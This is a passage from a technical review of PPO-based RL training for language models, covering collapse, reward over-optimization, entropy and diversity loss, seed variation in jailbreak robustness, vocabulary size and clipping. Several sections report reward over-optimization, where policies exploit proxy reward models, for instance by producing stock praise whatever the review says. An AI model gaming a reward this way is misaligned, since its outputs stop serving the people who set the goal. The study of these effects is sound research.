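*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) documents a collapse in more detail. Yu, Li and Wu trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with Clip-Cov, a variant of the clipped objective that has no value model. Accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

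Such a collapse can sustain itself. The training software compared each response with others to the same prompt, so if all eight fail, each gets the average reward and an advantage of zero, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. PPO's value model would delay this, because it would still predict some success at first, so the failures would get negative advantages. Once its predictions also fell to zero, that signal would disappear too.

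### Measuring reward over-optimization

Over-optimization is hard to measure with human raters because each data point needs many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They ran PPO against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty.

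The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The formula fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score peaks at 0.74, when the KL divergence is about 55 nats. At about 403 nats it is back to zero, its starting level, and further training makes the policy worse than it was before PPO.

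Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it did not over-optimize more.

The KL penalty was less useful than its standard use in PPO would suggest. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

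Gao and colleagues think most of the decline comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may score them higher even where the extra length no longer helps, and PPO will then push the policy towards longer answers. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies produce very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

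Fresh data should therefore help. If developers cover the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of $\beta d \log k$. In the example above, four stages would raise the score at the old peak from 0.74 to 1.76. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. Bai and colleagues' weekly retraining uses the same idea.

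The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. The gold model had the same architecture as the proxies, and the experiment leaves out cases where the labels themselves don't reflect the intended goal, as when Ziegler and colleagues' labelers rewarded copying.

Over-optimization also occurs in methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. In place of the gold score, it used GPT-4's comparisons of model outputs with human-written answers. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a formula for its effect, so a developer can't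 use their curves to work out how far a policy can safely be optimized with a given dataset.

### Entropy collapse

A policy can also become too certain while its reward is still rising. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is 0.69 nats when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 nats when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. At zero entropy, the policy always produces the same token in a given state, so sampling again from the same prompt gives the same response.

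Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured entropy in 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters during training on math and coding problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Performance $R$ closely followed $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, where $H$ is entropy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each model and dataset. The formula limits performance to $b - a$, which is reached when entropy is zero.

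The reason lies in which tokens the updates favour. For a small update, the change in entropy in a given state is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\, \Delta z(a)\big)$$

where $z(a)$ is the token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Take two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Raising the logit of the likely token by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.022, and raising that of the unlikely token by 0.1 increases it by the same amount. A policy that is already good tends to give high probability to tokens with high advantages, so most updates make it more certain. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, put much of the blame on PPO's clipping rule, which leaves rare tokens little room to grow.

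Entropy and performance both level off as training goes on, so the formula alone does not prove that low entropy holds performance back. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether performance improves. Cui and colleagues tried this with two methods that restrict updates on the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the training library's documentation for these experiments, gives average scores on seven math benchmarks.

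| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise associates faster entropy collapse with worse test results, and finds that more updates per batch speed up the collapse.

However, Yu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy when they compared six training methods. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training and still reached 61% on MATH500 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 71% with a 7-billion-parameter one. They also found higher entropy in failed responses than in successful ones, so entropy may fall partly because the model makes fewer mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter run that collapsed used Clip-Cov, one of the two methods that had worked well for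 Cui and colleagues at that size. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once and updated only a small set of added weights, so it's unclear whether chance or the set-up explains the different result.

Low entropy may still cause harm that accuracy does not measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse are also more poorly calibrated, so their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right.

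Almost all of this evidence comes from GRPO and similar methods with verifiable rewards. Cui and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty, which would have slowed the fall in entropy. PPO shares the clipped objective, but these experiments don't show how quickly entropy falls in a standard RLHF run with a value model.

### Loss of diversity

Entropy describes single tokens, but users notice that whole responses resemble each other. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF makes responses more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, does not restore the diversity that training has removed.

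RLHF is partly supposed to reduce diversity, since a model that no longer gives bad answers has fewer kinds of answer left. Another study cited in the same paper found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity than others when only high-quality responses are counted. But useful variety can disappear too. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that a model gave to math problems. Reinforcement learning reduced the number, especially on problems the model had not yet solved, where trying something else would have been most useful. The paper attributes this to the model becoming more certain on problems it can solve and carrying that certainty over to the rest.

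Restoring variety without losing quality is difficult. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an attempt that reversed the direction of the KL penalty in PPO and DPO, which made responses more varied but worse. The paper's own method adds a reward for novelty, and the paper reports more diversity at about the same quality. The loss of variety matters for alignment because a model may give everyone the same answer to questions on which people reasonably disagree. However, these studies mostly measure differences in wording, meaning or final answers, not in the values the answers express.

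### Would a second run be equally safe?

If repeating a training run can produce a model that behaves differently, a safety test of one model is weak evidence about the model from the next run. The test still applies to the model the developer tested and released, but it can't show that the training method produces safe models.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two separate safety-training runs per pretrained model. The two safety-training runs differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training examples. The study sampled 20 responses from every model to each of about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

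The safety training seed accounted for 19% of the variation in how often the safeguards failed, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 37%. The failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts, so the seed had little effect on which prompts succeeded. But the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 67% of pairs, so a developer who blocks the worst attack on one model may overlook the worst attack on the other.

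*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the same data and settings scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. This was the widest gap in the experiment.

Some apparent differences between models are only noise in the test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single model switched between refusing and answering a request in 7.8% of cases at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, when only the sampling seed or its equivalent varied. Because one response per prompt is too few to compare two training runs, Chang and colleagues collected 20 and corrected for the remaining noise.

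None of these experiments used PPO. Chang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the Llama model had ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because the policy generates its own training data and an early difference can affect all later training. Results can still be consistent, however. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with three seeds. The standard deviation in the success rate was at most about 0.5 percentage points for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 for 7-billion-parameter ones, and the models failed in similar ways each time. Whether safety behaviour is as repeatable under PPO is an open question.

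### Who can afford failed runs?

If a run succeeds with probability $p$ and developers repeat it until it works, they need $1/p$ runs on average. Stiennon and colleagues' larger run took 320 GPU-days. At a hypothetical success rate of 50%, a successful run of that size would take 640 GPU-days on average if every failure ran to the end. In practice, developers can stop many collapsed runs early. Over-optimized runs are more expensive to catch because developers have to pay for the held-out judgements.

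This should favour organizations with large computing budgets and staff who recognize the warning signs. Verma, who worked with one or a few GPUs, complains that published papers leave out the failures and assume far larger clusters, though this is one practitioner's experience. Published recipes and free training software reduce the advantage, but its size is unknown because there are no good figures on how often PPO runs fail at different organizations.

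### Does instability lead to weaker optimization?

To try to prevent a collapse, a developer can use a lower learning rate, a stronger KL penalty or fewer updates. Abdulhai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.1 for the maze, against 0.01 for most other tasks, and PPO still did poorly there. They did not report a comparison showing how much the stronger penalty reduced performance.

Weaker optimization doesn't always reduce quality. In Gao and colleagues' curve, stopping before the peak gives up real quality, but stopping after it prevents further loss. The Skywork results also suggest that fewer updates per batch can improve the final model. Caution therefore reduces quality only when the reward is good enough to justify further training. Commercial developers don't disclose how often they accept a weaker model in exchange for a stable run.

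### Better alignment or just a steadier run?

A new method may appear to align models better when it has only avoided a failure that spoiled the baseline. Suppose two methods follow the same curve, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ as before. The first stops at 55 nats with a gold score of 0.74, while the second continues to 200 nats and drops to 0.50. A comparison of the final models would favour the first method, although the second would have scored the same if it had stopped at 55 nats.

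Yu and colleagues' collapsed run shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. Clip-Cov would have looked reasonable for the larger model at step 3,600 and useless at step 4,000. For a fairer comparison, researchers could train each method with several seeds, choose each run's best checkpoint using held-out judgements, and score those checkpoints on fresh prompts. They could also report how many runs failed, since a method that rarely collapses is valuable even if its best models are no better.

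Chen and colleagues distinguish improvements in stability from improvements in matching human preferences. They present their method, which divides the reward among sentences and then tokens, as more stable than its competitors but only "competitive" at matching human preferences. Many comparisons report just one final score for each method, so readers can't tell how much of a gain comes from stability.

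## Does a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens make PPO unstable?

When PPO learned to play Atari games, it chose from a small set of joystick moves, whereas GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. Many researchers have suspected that this difference is why reinforcement learning is hard to run on text. The policy learns about a token only by sampling it, so with a large vocabulary it may rarely come across the good ones. A few samples from so many options also give a noisy estimate of the gradient.

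Both problems are real for a model that starts from random weights, but the evidence is much weaker for a pretrained model. Most of that evidence shows slow learning, not training collapse.

### How vocabulary size affects the gradient

Suppose that only one token is right in a given state. The policy gives it probability $p$, and it earns a reward of 1 while all other tokens earn 0. With REINFORCE and no baseline, a sample of the right token gives the gradient estimate $v = \nabla \log \pi(\text{right token})$, and any other sample gives zero. The average estimate is $pv$ and its variance is $p(1-p)\lVert v \rVert^2$. Averaging over $N$ samples divides the variance by $N$, so

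$$\frac{\lVert \text{average} \rVert^2}{\text{variance}} = \frac{N p}{1-p}$$

The signal matches the noise when the number of samples is $N = (1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right token. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens needs 49,999 samples, while a model that already gives the right token a probability of 20% needs four. Vocabulary size is not in the formula, so in this simple case it matters only if it lowers $p$.

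### Early experiments on translation

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues raised the problem in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), where they trained small networks for translation, summarization and image captioning. For translation, the reward was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. They never got REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random policy.

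The solution, MIXER, starts with ordinary supervised training. It then uses REINFORCE for the last two or three tokens of each sentence and continues supervised training on the rest. Later stages extend REINFORCE to more of the sentence until it covers the whole sentence. On German-to-English translation, MIXER scored 20.73, against 17.74 for supervised training alone.

Ranzato and colleagues use perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, to explain the benefit of supervised training. A random model's perplexity is close to the size of its vocabulary, about 10,000 here, while a good model trained on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50. Supervised training narrowed the choice by a factor of about 200, with the full vocabulary still available.

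Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, tried to reduce the noise with a critic that predicts a value for every token in the vocabulary, including those the policy did not sample. The gradient can then sum over all tokens:

$$\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(a, s)$$

where $Q(a, s)$ is the critic's prediction for token $a$. This removes the noise from sampling a single token, but the critic has to judge tokens it has hardly ever seen. It sometimes gave very high values to tokens that the policy almost never produced, and these errors could make training diverge. The algorithm converged only after the researchers added a penalty that pulled all the predictions towards their average.

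In this case, a large vocabulary caused instability. PPO avoids this particular problem because its value model predicts one number for each state rather than one for each token. Bahdanau and colleagues also tested a method closer to PPO's design, in which the critic only supplied a baseline for REINFORCE. On German-to-English translation, this method scored 22.24, compared with 21.66 for the full actor-critic method, 20.92 for REINFORCE with a simpler baseline and 19.33 for supervised training. On a larger English-to-French dataset, where both methods also kept some supervised training, the full actor-critic method scored 30.85 and the method closer to PPO scored 29.83.

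### Can reinforcement learning promote an unlikely token?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that starting from a pretrained model was enough to make reinforcement learning work with a large vocabulary. They simulated REINFORCE on next-token probabilities from a trained translation model with 30,715 tokens. The reward was 2 for the token chosen as correct, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. The correct token became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps.

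In a real translation system, when the correct token was not ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time. REINFORCE raised the BLEU score only from 30.31 to 30.73.

They also found that training tends to make likely tokens even likelier, whatever the reward. Suppose a policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, both always earn a reward of 1, and a single weight favours A. The gradient estimate is $+0.1$ when the policy samples A and $-0.9$ when it samples B. The average is zero, but about nine samples in ten make A more likely. A translation model rarely sees the same context more than a few times, so it may never sample B and get the large correction. Choshen and colleagues suspected that this "peakiness effect" explained much of the improvement that earlier studies had credited to the reward.

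In the example, a baseline of 1 would remove the effect, since both advantages would be zero. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the earlier analysis had neglected such baselines. They repeated the experiments in two settings, one where the model had already trained on the same kind of text and one where it had to adapt to a new kind. They also tested minimum risk training, a related method that compares several translations of the same sentence.

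| Training after pretraining | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, minus the average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the new text | – | 29.38 |

Training with a constant reward brought almost no improvement, so the reward did matter. Subtracting the average reward and comparing several samples both helped. Subtracting the average reward also moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, as did a higher sampling temperature, so unlikely tokens can rise. The improvement was small on familiar text because the model had little left to learn there. Kiegeland and Kreutzer do agree with the earlier researchers that all these methods would fail on randomly initialized models.

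### Testing a smaller vocabulary

Unlike these studies, *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022) varied the size of the vocabulary. Its models, which translated into English, had either 17,000 to 31,000 output tokens or only 1,000. After their initial training, they received minimum risk training combined with some supervised training.

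| Source language | BLEU before and after, large vocabulary | BLEU before and after, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07 → 25.67 | 21.83 → 23.23 |
| Czech | 15.16 → 15.33 | 13.79 → 14.62 |
| Russian | 16.67 → 16.90 | 14.63 → 15.73 |
| Turkish | 12.76 → 12.98 | 10.37 → 11.96 |

The average improvement was 1.2 points with the small vocabulary and 0.3 with the large one. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but it is seriously weakened by the fact that the small-vocabulary models started out worse in every language. They had more room to improve, and they still finished behind. A small vocabulary also splits words into more pieces, so the model makes more decisions per sentence. Finally, the experiment measured how much the models learned rather than how often training failed.

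In a second experiment, Yehudai and colleagues kept the same vocabulary but changed the output layer, which holds a list of weights for each token. They copied these weights from BERT, a language model in which words with similar uses have similar weights, and kept them fixed during reinforcement learning. What the model learned about one word could then carry over to related words. This improved the results of reinforcement learning by 1.5 BLEU points on average. A large vocabulary is therefore less of a problem when the model does not have to learn about each token separately.

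Another way to test the hypothesis is to draw more samples, which should help a great deal if training suffers because it rarely finds good tokens. *ESRL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports results for REINFORCE on German-to-English translation with different numbers of samples per sentence. Supervised training alone scored 33.77. REINFORCE scored 33.91 with one sample and 34.41 with 15, but training time more than doubled. The paper's own method, which draws more samples for sentences the model translates badly and fewer for the rest, scored 34.79 with a maximum of 15. Varying the number of samples at random instead gave a score of only 33.61. Extra exploration seems to help mainly where the model is still weak.

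### RL4LMs, GRUE and NLPO

These studies used REINFORCE and related methods. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) examined the same question for PPO in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They proposed that the size of the action space is a core cause of instability when existing algorithms train language models. They also released RL4LMs, a software library that runs PPO and similar algorithms on language models with any reward function, and GRUE, a benchmark with seven tasks.

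| Dataset | Input | Desired output |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Start of a film review | A positive continuation |
| CommonGen | A set of concepts | A sentence that uses all of them |
| CNN/Daily Mail | A news article | A summary |
| ToTTo | Highlighted parts of a Wikipedia table | An accurate description |
| WMT-16 | English text | A German translation |
| NarrativeQA | A story and a question | An answer |
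| DailyDialog | A conversation so far | The next reply |

Each task has automatic measures of how well the output accomplishes the task and how natural it sounds. The policy was GPT-2 (117 million parameters) for film reviews and T5 (220 million) for all other tasks.

NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization) is PPO with a mask on the vocabulary. It keeps a second copy of the policy and updates that copy only every few iterations. At each step, NLPO ranks the tokens by their probability under this older copy and keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold, $p$. The current policy can then sample only from that set. The KL penalty and the clipped objective work as in ordinary PPO.

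Suppose that, after "The film was", the older copy gives "great" a probability of 0.5, "good" 0.3, "fine" 0.12 and "bad" 0.05, with the remaining 0.03 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. With $p = 0.9$, the mask keeps "great", "good" and "fine", whose probabilities add up to 0.92, so the policy has three options instead of about 50,000.

On the automatic measures, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone on six of the seven tasks. NLPO also beat PPO on these measures on all seven tasks when both followed supervised training, but the difference was small in the detailed results for film reviews.

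### The film-review experiment

The policy read up to 64 tokens of a review and added 48 more. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of the result from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. Perplexity measured naturalness, with lower values being better. The results below are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 0.489 | 32.2 |
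| Supervised training | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without the KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

NLPO's lead over PPO was 0.009. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.012 for PPO and 0.023 for NLPO, so chance could easily explain the lead. A better-tuned NLPO, which refreshed its mask every 20 iterations, had a more convincing lead, scoring 0.637 for sentiment against PPO's 0.605, with slightly lower perplexity. But that was the best of four refresh intervals the researchers tried.

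The variation between seeds does not clearly support Ramamurthy and colleagues' claim that NLPO is more stable than PPO. NLPO's sentiment scores varied more than PPO's at all three limits they tested on the KL divergence, but varied less than PPO's without a KL penalty and in the better-tuned version.

Removing the KL penalty had a far greater effect than adding the mask. Without the penalty, both algorithms over-optimized the reward and learned to produce stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!", whatever the review was about, and the mask did little to prevent this.

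Human raters also scored the two algorithms about equally. For each method, three people rated each of 100 continuations. With the KL penalty, coherence averaged 3.46 for PPO and 3.49 for NLPO, while the real reviews scored 4.13. Sentiment averaged 3.58 for PPO and 3.61 for NLPO. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.9 for both). When supervised training came first, NLPO had a small but significant lead in sentiment (3.73 against 3.64) and none in coherence. The raters agreed with each other only weakly.

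### Fewer tokens or an extra constraint?

Tightening the mask lowered sentiment scores in the better-tuned version of NLPO, although it should have raised them if a large vocabulary were the problem. Sentiment was 0.637 with $p = 0.9$, 0.619 with 0.7, 0.588 with 0.5 and 0.579 with 0.1, while perplexity barely changed. However, the policy can hardly explore with $p = 0.1$, because the mask leaves only one token whenever the most likely token has a probability above 10%. The results suggest that masking the least likely tokens may help a little and that masking more does harm.

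Besides reducing the number of tokens, the mask ties the policy to a recent version of itself, while the KL penalty ties it to the original model. Ramamurthy and colleagues think the mask's constraint is probably the main reason for NLPO's better results, because the recent version has already learned something about the task. By their account, then, the comparison with PPO does not isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

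The size of the difference for plain PPO is also uncertain. For film reviews, the listed decoding settings restrict every method to the 50 most likely tokens. If the same settings applied to the rollouts, PPO was already sampling from only 50 tokens during training, and the mask just reduced that number further.

Changing the discount factor caused more trouble than the lack of a mask. The standard value was $\gamma = 0.95$, at which the first of 48 tokens gets only 9% of the credit for the final score. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models today, PPO's perplexity rose from 33.5 to 41.0, and NLPO's rose from 32.7 to 43.7 even though it masks the vocabulary. The researchers see this as evidence against treating the whole response as one action. But discounting also weakens the reward's influence on early tokens, so $\gamma = 1$ may have done its damage by making the optimization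 stronger.

On CommonGen, PPO's score depended heavily on the model it started from. CIDEr, one of the benchmark's measures, compares a generated sentence with human-written ones. With the same vocabulary and reward, PPO scored 7.3 on CIDEr when it started from the pretrained model and 16.8 when it started after supervised training. NLPO, with the same vocabulary, scored 16.6 from the same supervised start.

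### Evidence from RLHF

Ranzato, Bahdanau and their colleagues used networks that were tiny by today's standards. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the failures blamed on large action spaces came from starting with random or weak policies, whereas pretrained models already favour a few plausible tokens. If they are right, gradient noise should be a minor problem in RLHF, and PPO's protections against it should be unnecessary.

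They tested this by weakening or removing parts of PPO. They first lowered $\lambda$ in the advantage formula, which reduces noise but adds bias from the value model. The reward during training was highest with $\lambda = 1$ and fell at each lower value tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0). If noise had been the main obstacle, at least a small reduction should have helped despite the added bias. But a poor value model could also explain this result, because it would make low values of $\lambda$ harmful even if noise was a serious problem. The run with $\lambda = 1$ also had some protection from noise, because it still used the value model as a baseline.

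In the other test, turning off clipping did no harm, as described earlier. Removing the probability ratio as well, which reduces PPO to an ordinary policy gradient, did no harm either. This shows that the policy changed little between the start and end of each batch. The small change may not be due to pretraining, since a low learning rate would have the same effect. The low average rate of clipping can also hide problems with rare tokens, whose ratios can change much more.

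Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with simpler policy-gradient training across several models and datasets, and report that the simpler method improved the win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%. The size of this gap depends partly on how well they tuned PPO. But both methods used the same large vocabulary, and the one with fewer safeguards did well, which is hard to explain if the vocabulary itself makes training unstable.

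### Nominal and effective numbers of actions

Much of the disagreement comes from two ways of counting actions. The nominal number is the vocabulary size. The effective number is how many tokens the policy is really choosing between, often measured as $e^H$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy in nats. If $n$ tokens are equally likely and the rest have zero probability, $e^H = n$.

A model with a 50,000-token vocabulary might respond to the prompt "The capital of France is" by giving "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "the" 0.05, and spreading the remaining 0.05 evenly over all other tokens. The entropy is then about 0.94 nats, so the effective number of actions is about 2.5. After "My favourite film is", the same model might have hundreds of reasonable options. The effective number of actions therefore changes from one token to the next, even though the vocabulary is fixed.

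Adding 50,000 tokens that the model never produces would double the vocabulary, but the rollouts and their gradients would stay the same. This is why a large vocabulary can make PPO fail on an untrained model but have little effect on a pretrained one. It also explains why supervised training before PPO helped so much on CommonGen, since it made sensible sentences more likely.

The policy can still pick unlikely tokens when the effective number is low. In the example, it picks something other than "Paris" or "the" one time in 20. Even much rarer events become likely over a long response. If the policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of choosing a token that ruins the answer, it will choose one in about 10% of 100-token responses, and ten times on average in a 10,000-token response.

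### Do these results apply to long reasoning?

The film-review continuations and Ahmadian and colleagues' texts were short, while a chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. A short calculation suggests that length adds more noise than vocabulary size. If we take the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the model's logits, its average squared length is

$$1 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$$

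This is 0.5 for two equally likely tokens and 0.99998 for 50,000, so the larger number of options only about doubles it. For a token with a probability of 95%, it is about 0.1. These amounts add up when every token in a response gets the same weight, so a response of 10,000 tokens has about 200 times the total of one with 50, if the model is equally certain in both. Averaging the loss over tokens rescales the total but does not identify which of the 10,000 choices earned the reward.

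Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, offer a theoretical reason why training can work on long texts anyway. They argue that the gradient calculation in a transformer already carries some information about how earlier tokens affect later reward, because later positions draw on earlier ones directly. Choosing a discrete token blocks part of this information. Their limit on the loss at each step is proportional to

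$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{\log |V|}}$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The loss is small when the policy is nearly certain, and they expect this to be true of most tokens after pretraining. At an entropy of 0.5 nats, the expression is 0.27 for a vocabulary of 1,000 and 0.21 for one of 50,000, so a larger vocabulary does not weaken the guarantee. Longer responses do, because the errors add up over later tokens and can grow along the way. The theory treats text as if it were continuous, so it is only a rough guide to real training.

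Recent experiments on reasoning point to a different problem, which is that the policy may explore too few tokens. Cui and colleagues measured an early fall in entropy, which means that the effective number of actions shrinks quickly even though the vocabulary stays the same size. Choshen and colleagues saw a similar effect in translation, called peakiness.

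## Why does PPO's clipping rule treat rare and common tokens differently?

PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so the change it allows is proportional to the old probability. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases to a token at 0.0001 once it reaches 0.00012, a gain of 0.00002. A token at 0.99 can fall to 0.792 before clipping applies, a loss of 0.198, which is 9,900 times as large.

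Qi and colleagues argue that this makes ratio clipping a poor fit for language models, because most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare. They say PPO restricts changes to rare tokens' probabilities too tightly, which slows learning, and lets common tokens' probabilities change too much, which can destabilize it. Their alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits how much probability moves rather than the ratio.

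The problem also occurs outside text generation. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) credits a 2019 method, TRGPPO, with showing that PPO restricts unlikely actions too much. This can happen even when there are few possible actions, if the policy rarely picks some of them. Language models sample unlikely tokens fairly often. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of all tokens sampled from one 30-billion-parameter model.

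Under PPO's clipping rule, rare tokens gain probability slowly. If a token's probability rises by 20% per batch, the token needs about 38 batches to go from 0.0001 to 0.1, and it usually gains only from batches in which the policy samples it.

### A one-sample estimate of total variation

TRPO's guarantee depends on total variation, which measures the change in the whole distribution. If $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the new one, then in any given state

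$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a) - \mu(a)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \mu(a)\left|\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} - 1\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,|r - 1|$$

Total variation is therefore half the average distance of the ratio from 1. PPO checks this distance only for the token that the policy sampled, so it estimates the average from a single draw.

Suppose the behaviour policy gives token A a probability of 0.9999 and token B 0.0001, and the new policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The total variation between the policies is 0.0099. A single sample estimates it as half the distance between the probability ratio and 1. If the sample is A, the ratio is 0.990 and the estimate is about 0.005. If the sample is B, the ratio is 100 and the estimate is 49.5, although total variation can never exceed 1. The estimates average to the correct value, but each one is wrong. On average,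 PPO would leave 9,999 of every 10,000 samples unclipped and would clip the remaining one if B had a positive advantage.

However, clipping rare tokens at PPO's upper limit also keeps a few samples with large ratios from dominating a batch when the advantage is positive. The ratio multiplies a token's contribution to the gradient, so without clipping, a token with a ratio of 100 would count 100 times as much as one with a ratio of 1. A rule that lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise faster needs another way to limit these weights. Qi and colleagues capped them at 5 in their large-model runs.

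### What does the improvement bound justify?

Qi and colleagues support their argument with the bound introduced earlier:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{surrogate gain} - 2\xi\, T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$$

Here $T$ is the maximum response length, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation in any state. The penalty grows with the square of the length because a change at one token also affects every state after it. Token $t$ has $T - t$ tokens after it, and summing $T - t$ over all tokens gives $T(T-1)/2$.

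In the earlier example, with $T = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the penalty was about $2\xi$, twice the maximum reward. The surrogate gain is at most $2\xi T \alpha$, which is also $2\xi$ here, so the bound guarantees almost nothing even in the best case. More generally, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $\alpha$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For the 16,384-token responses in the largest experiments, that limit is 0.00006. DPPO's threshold in most of those experiments was 0.2, more than 3,000 times higher.

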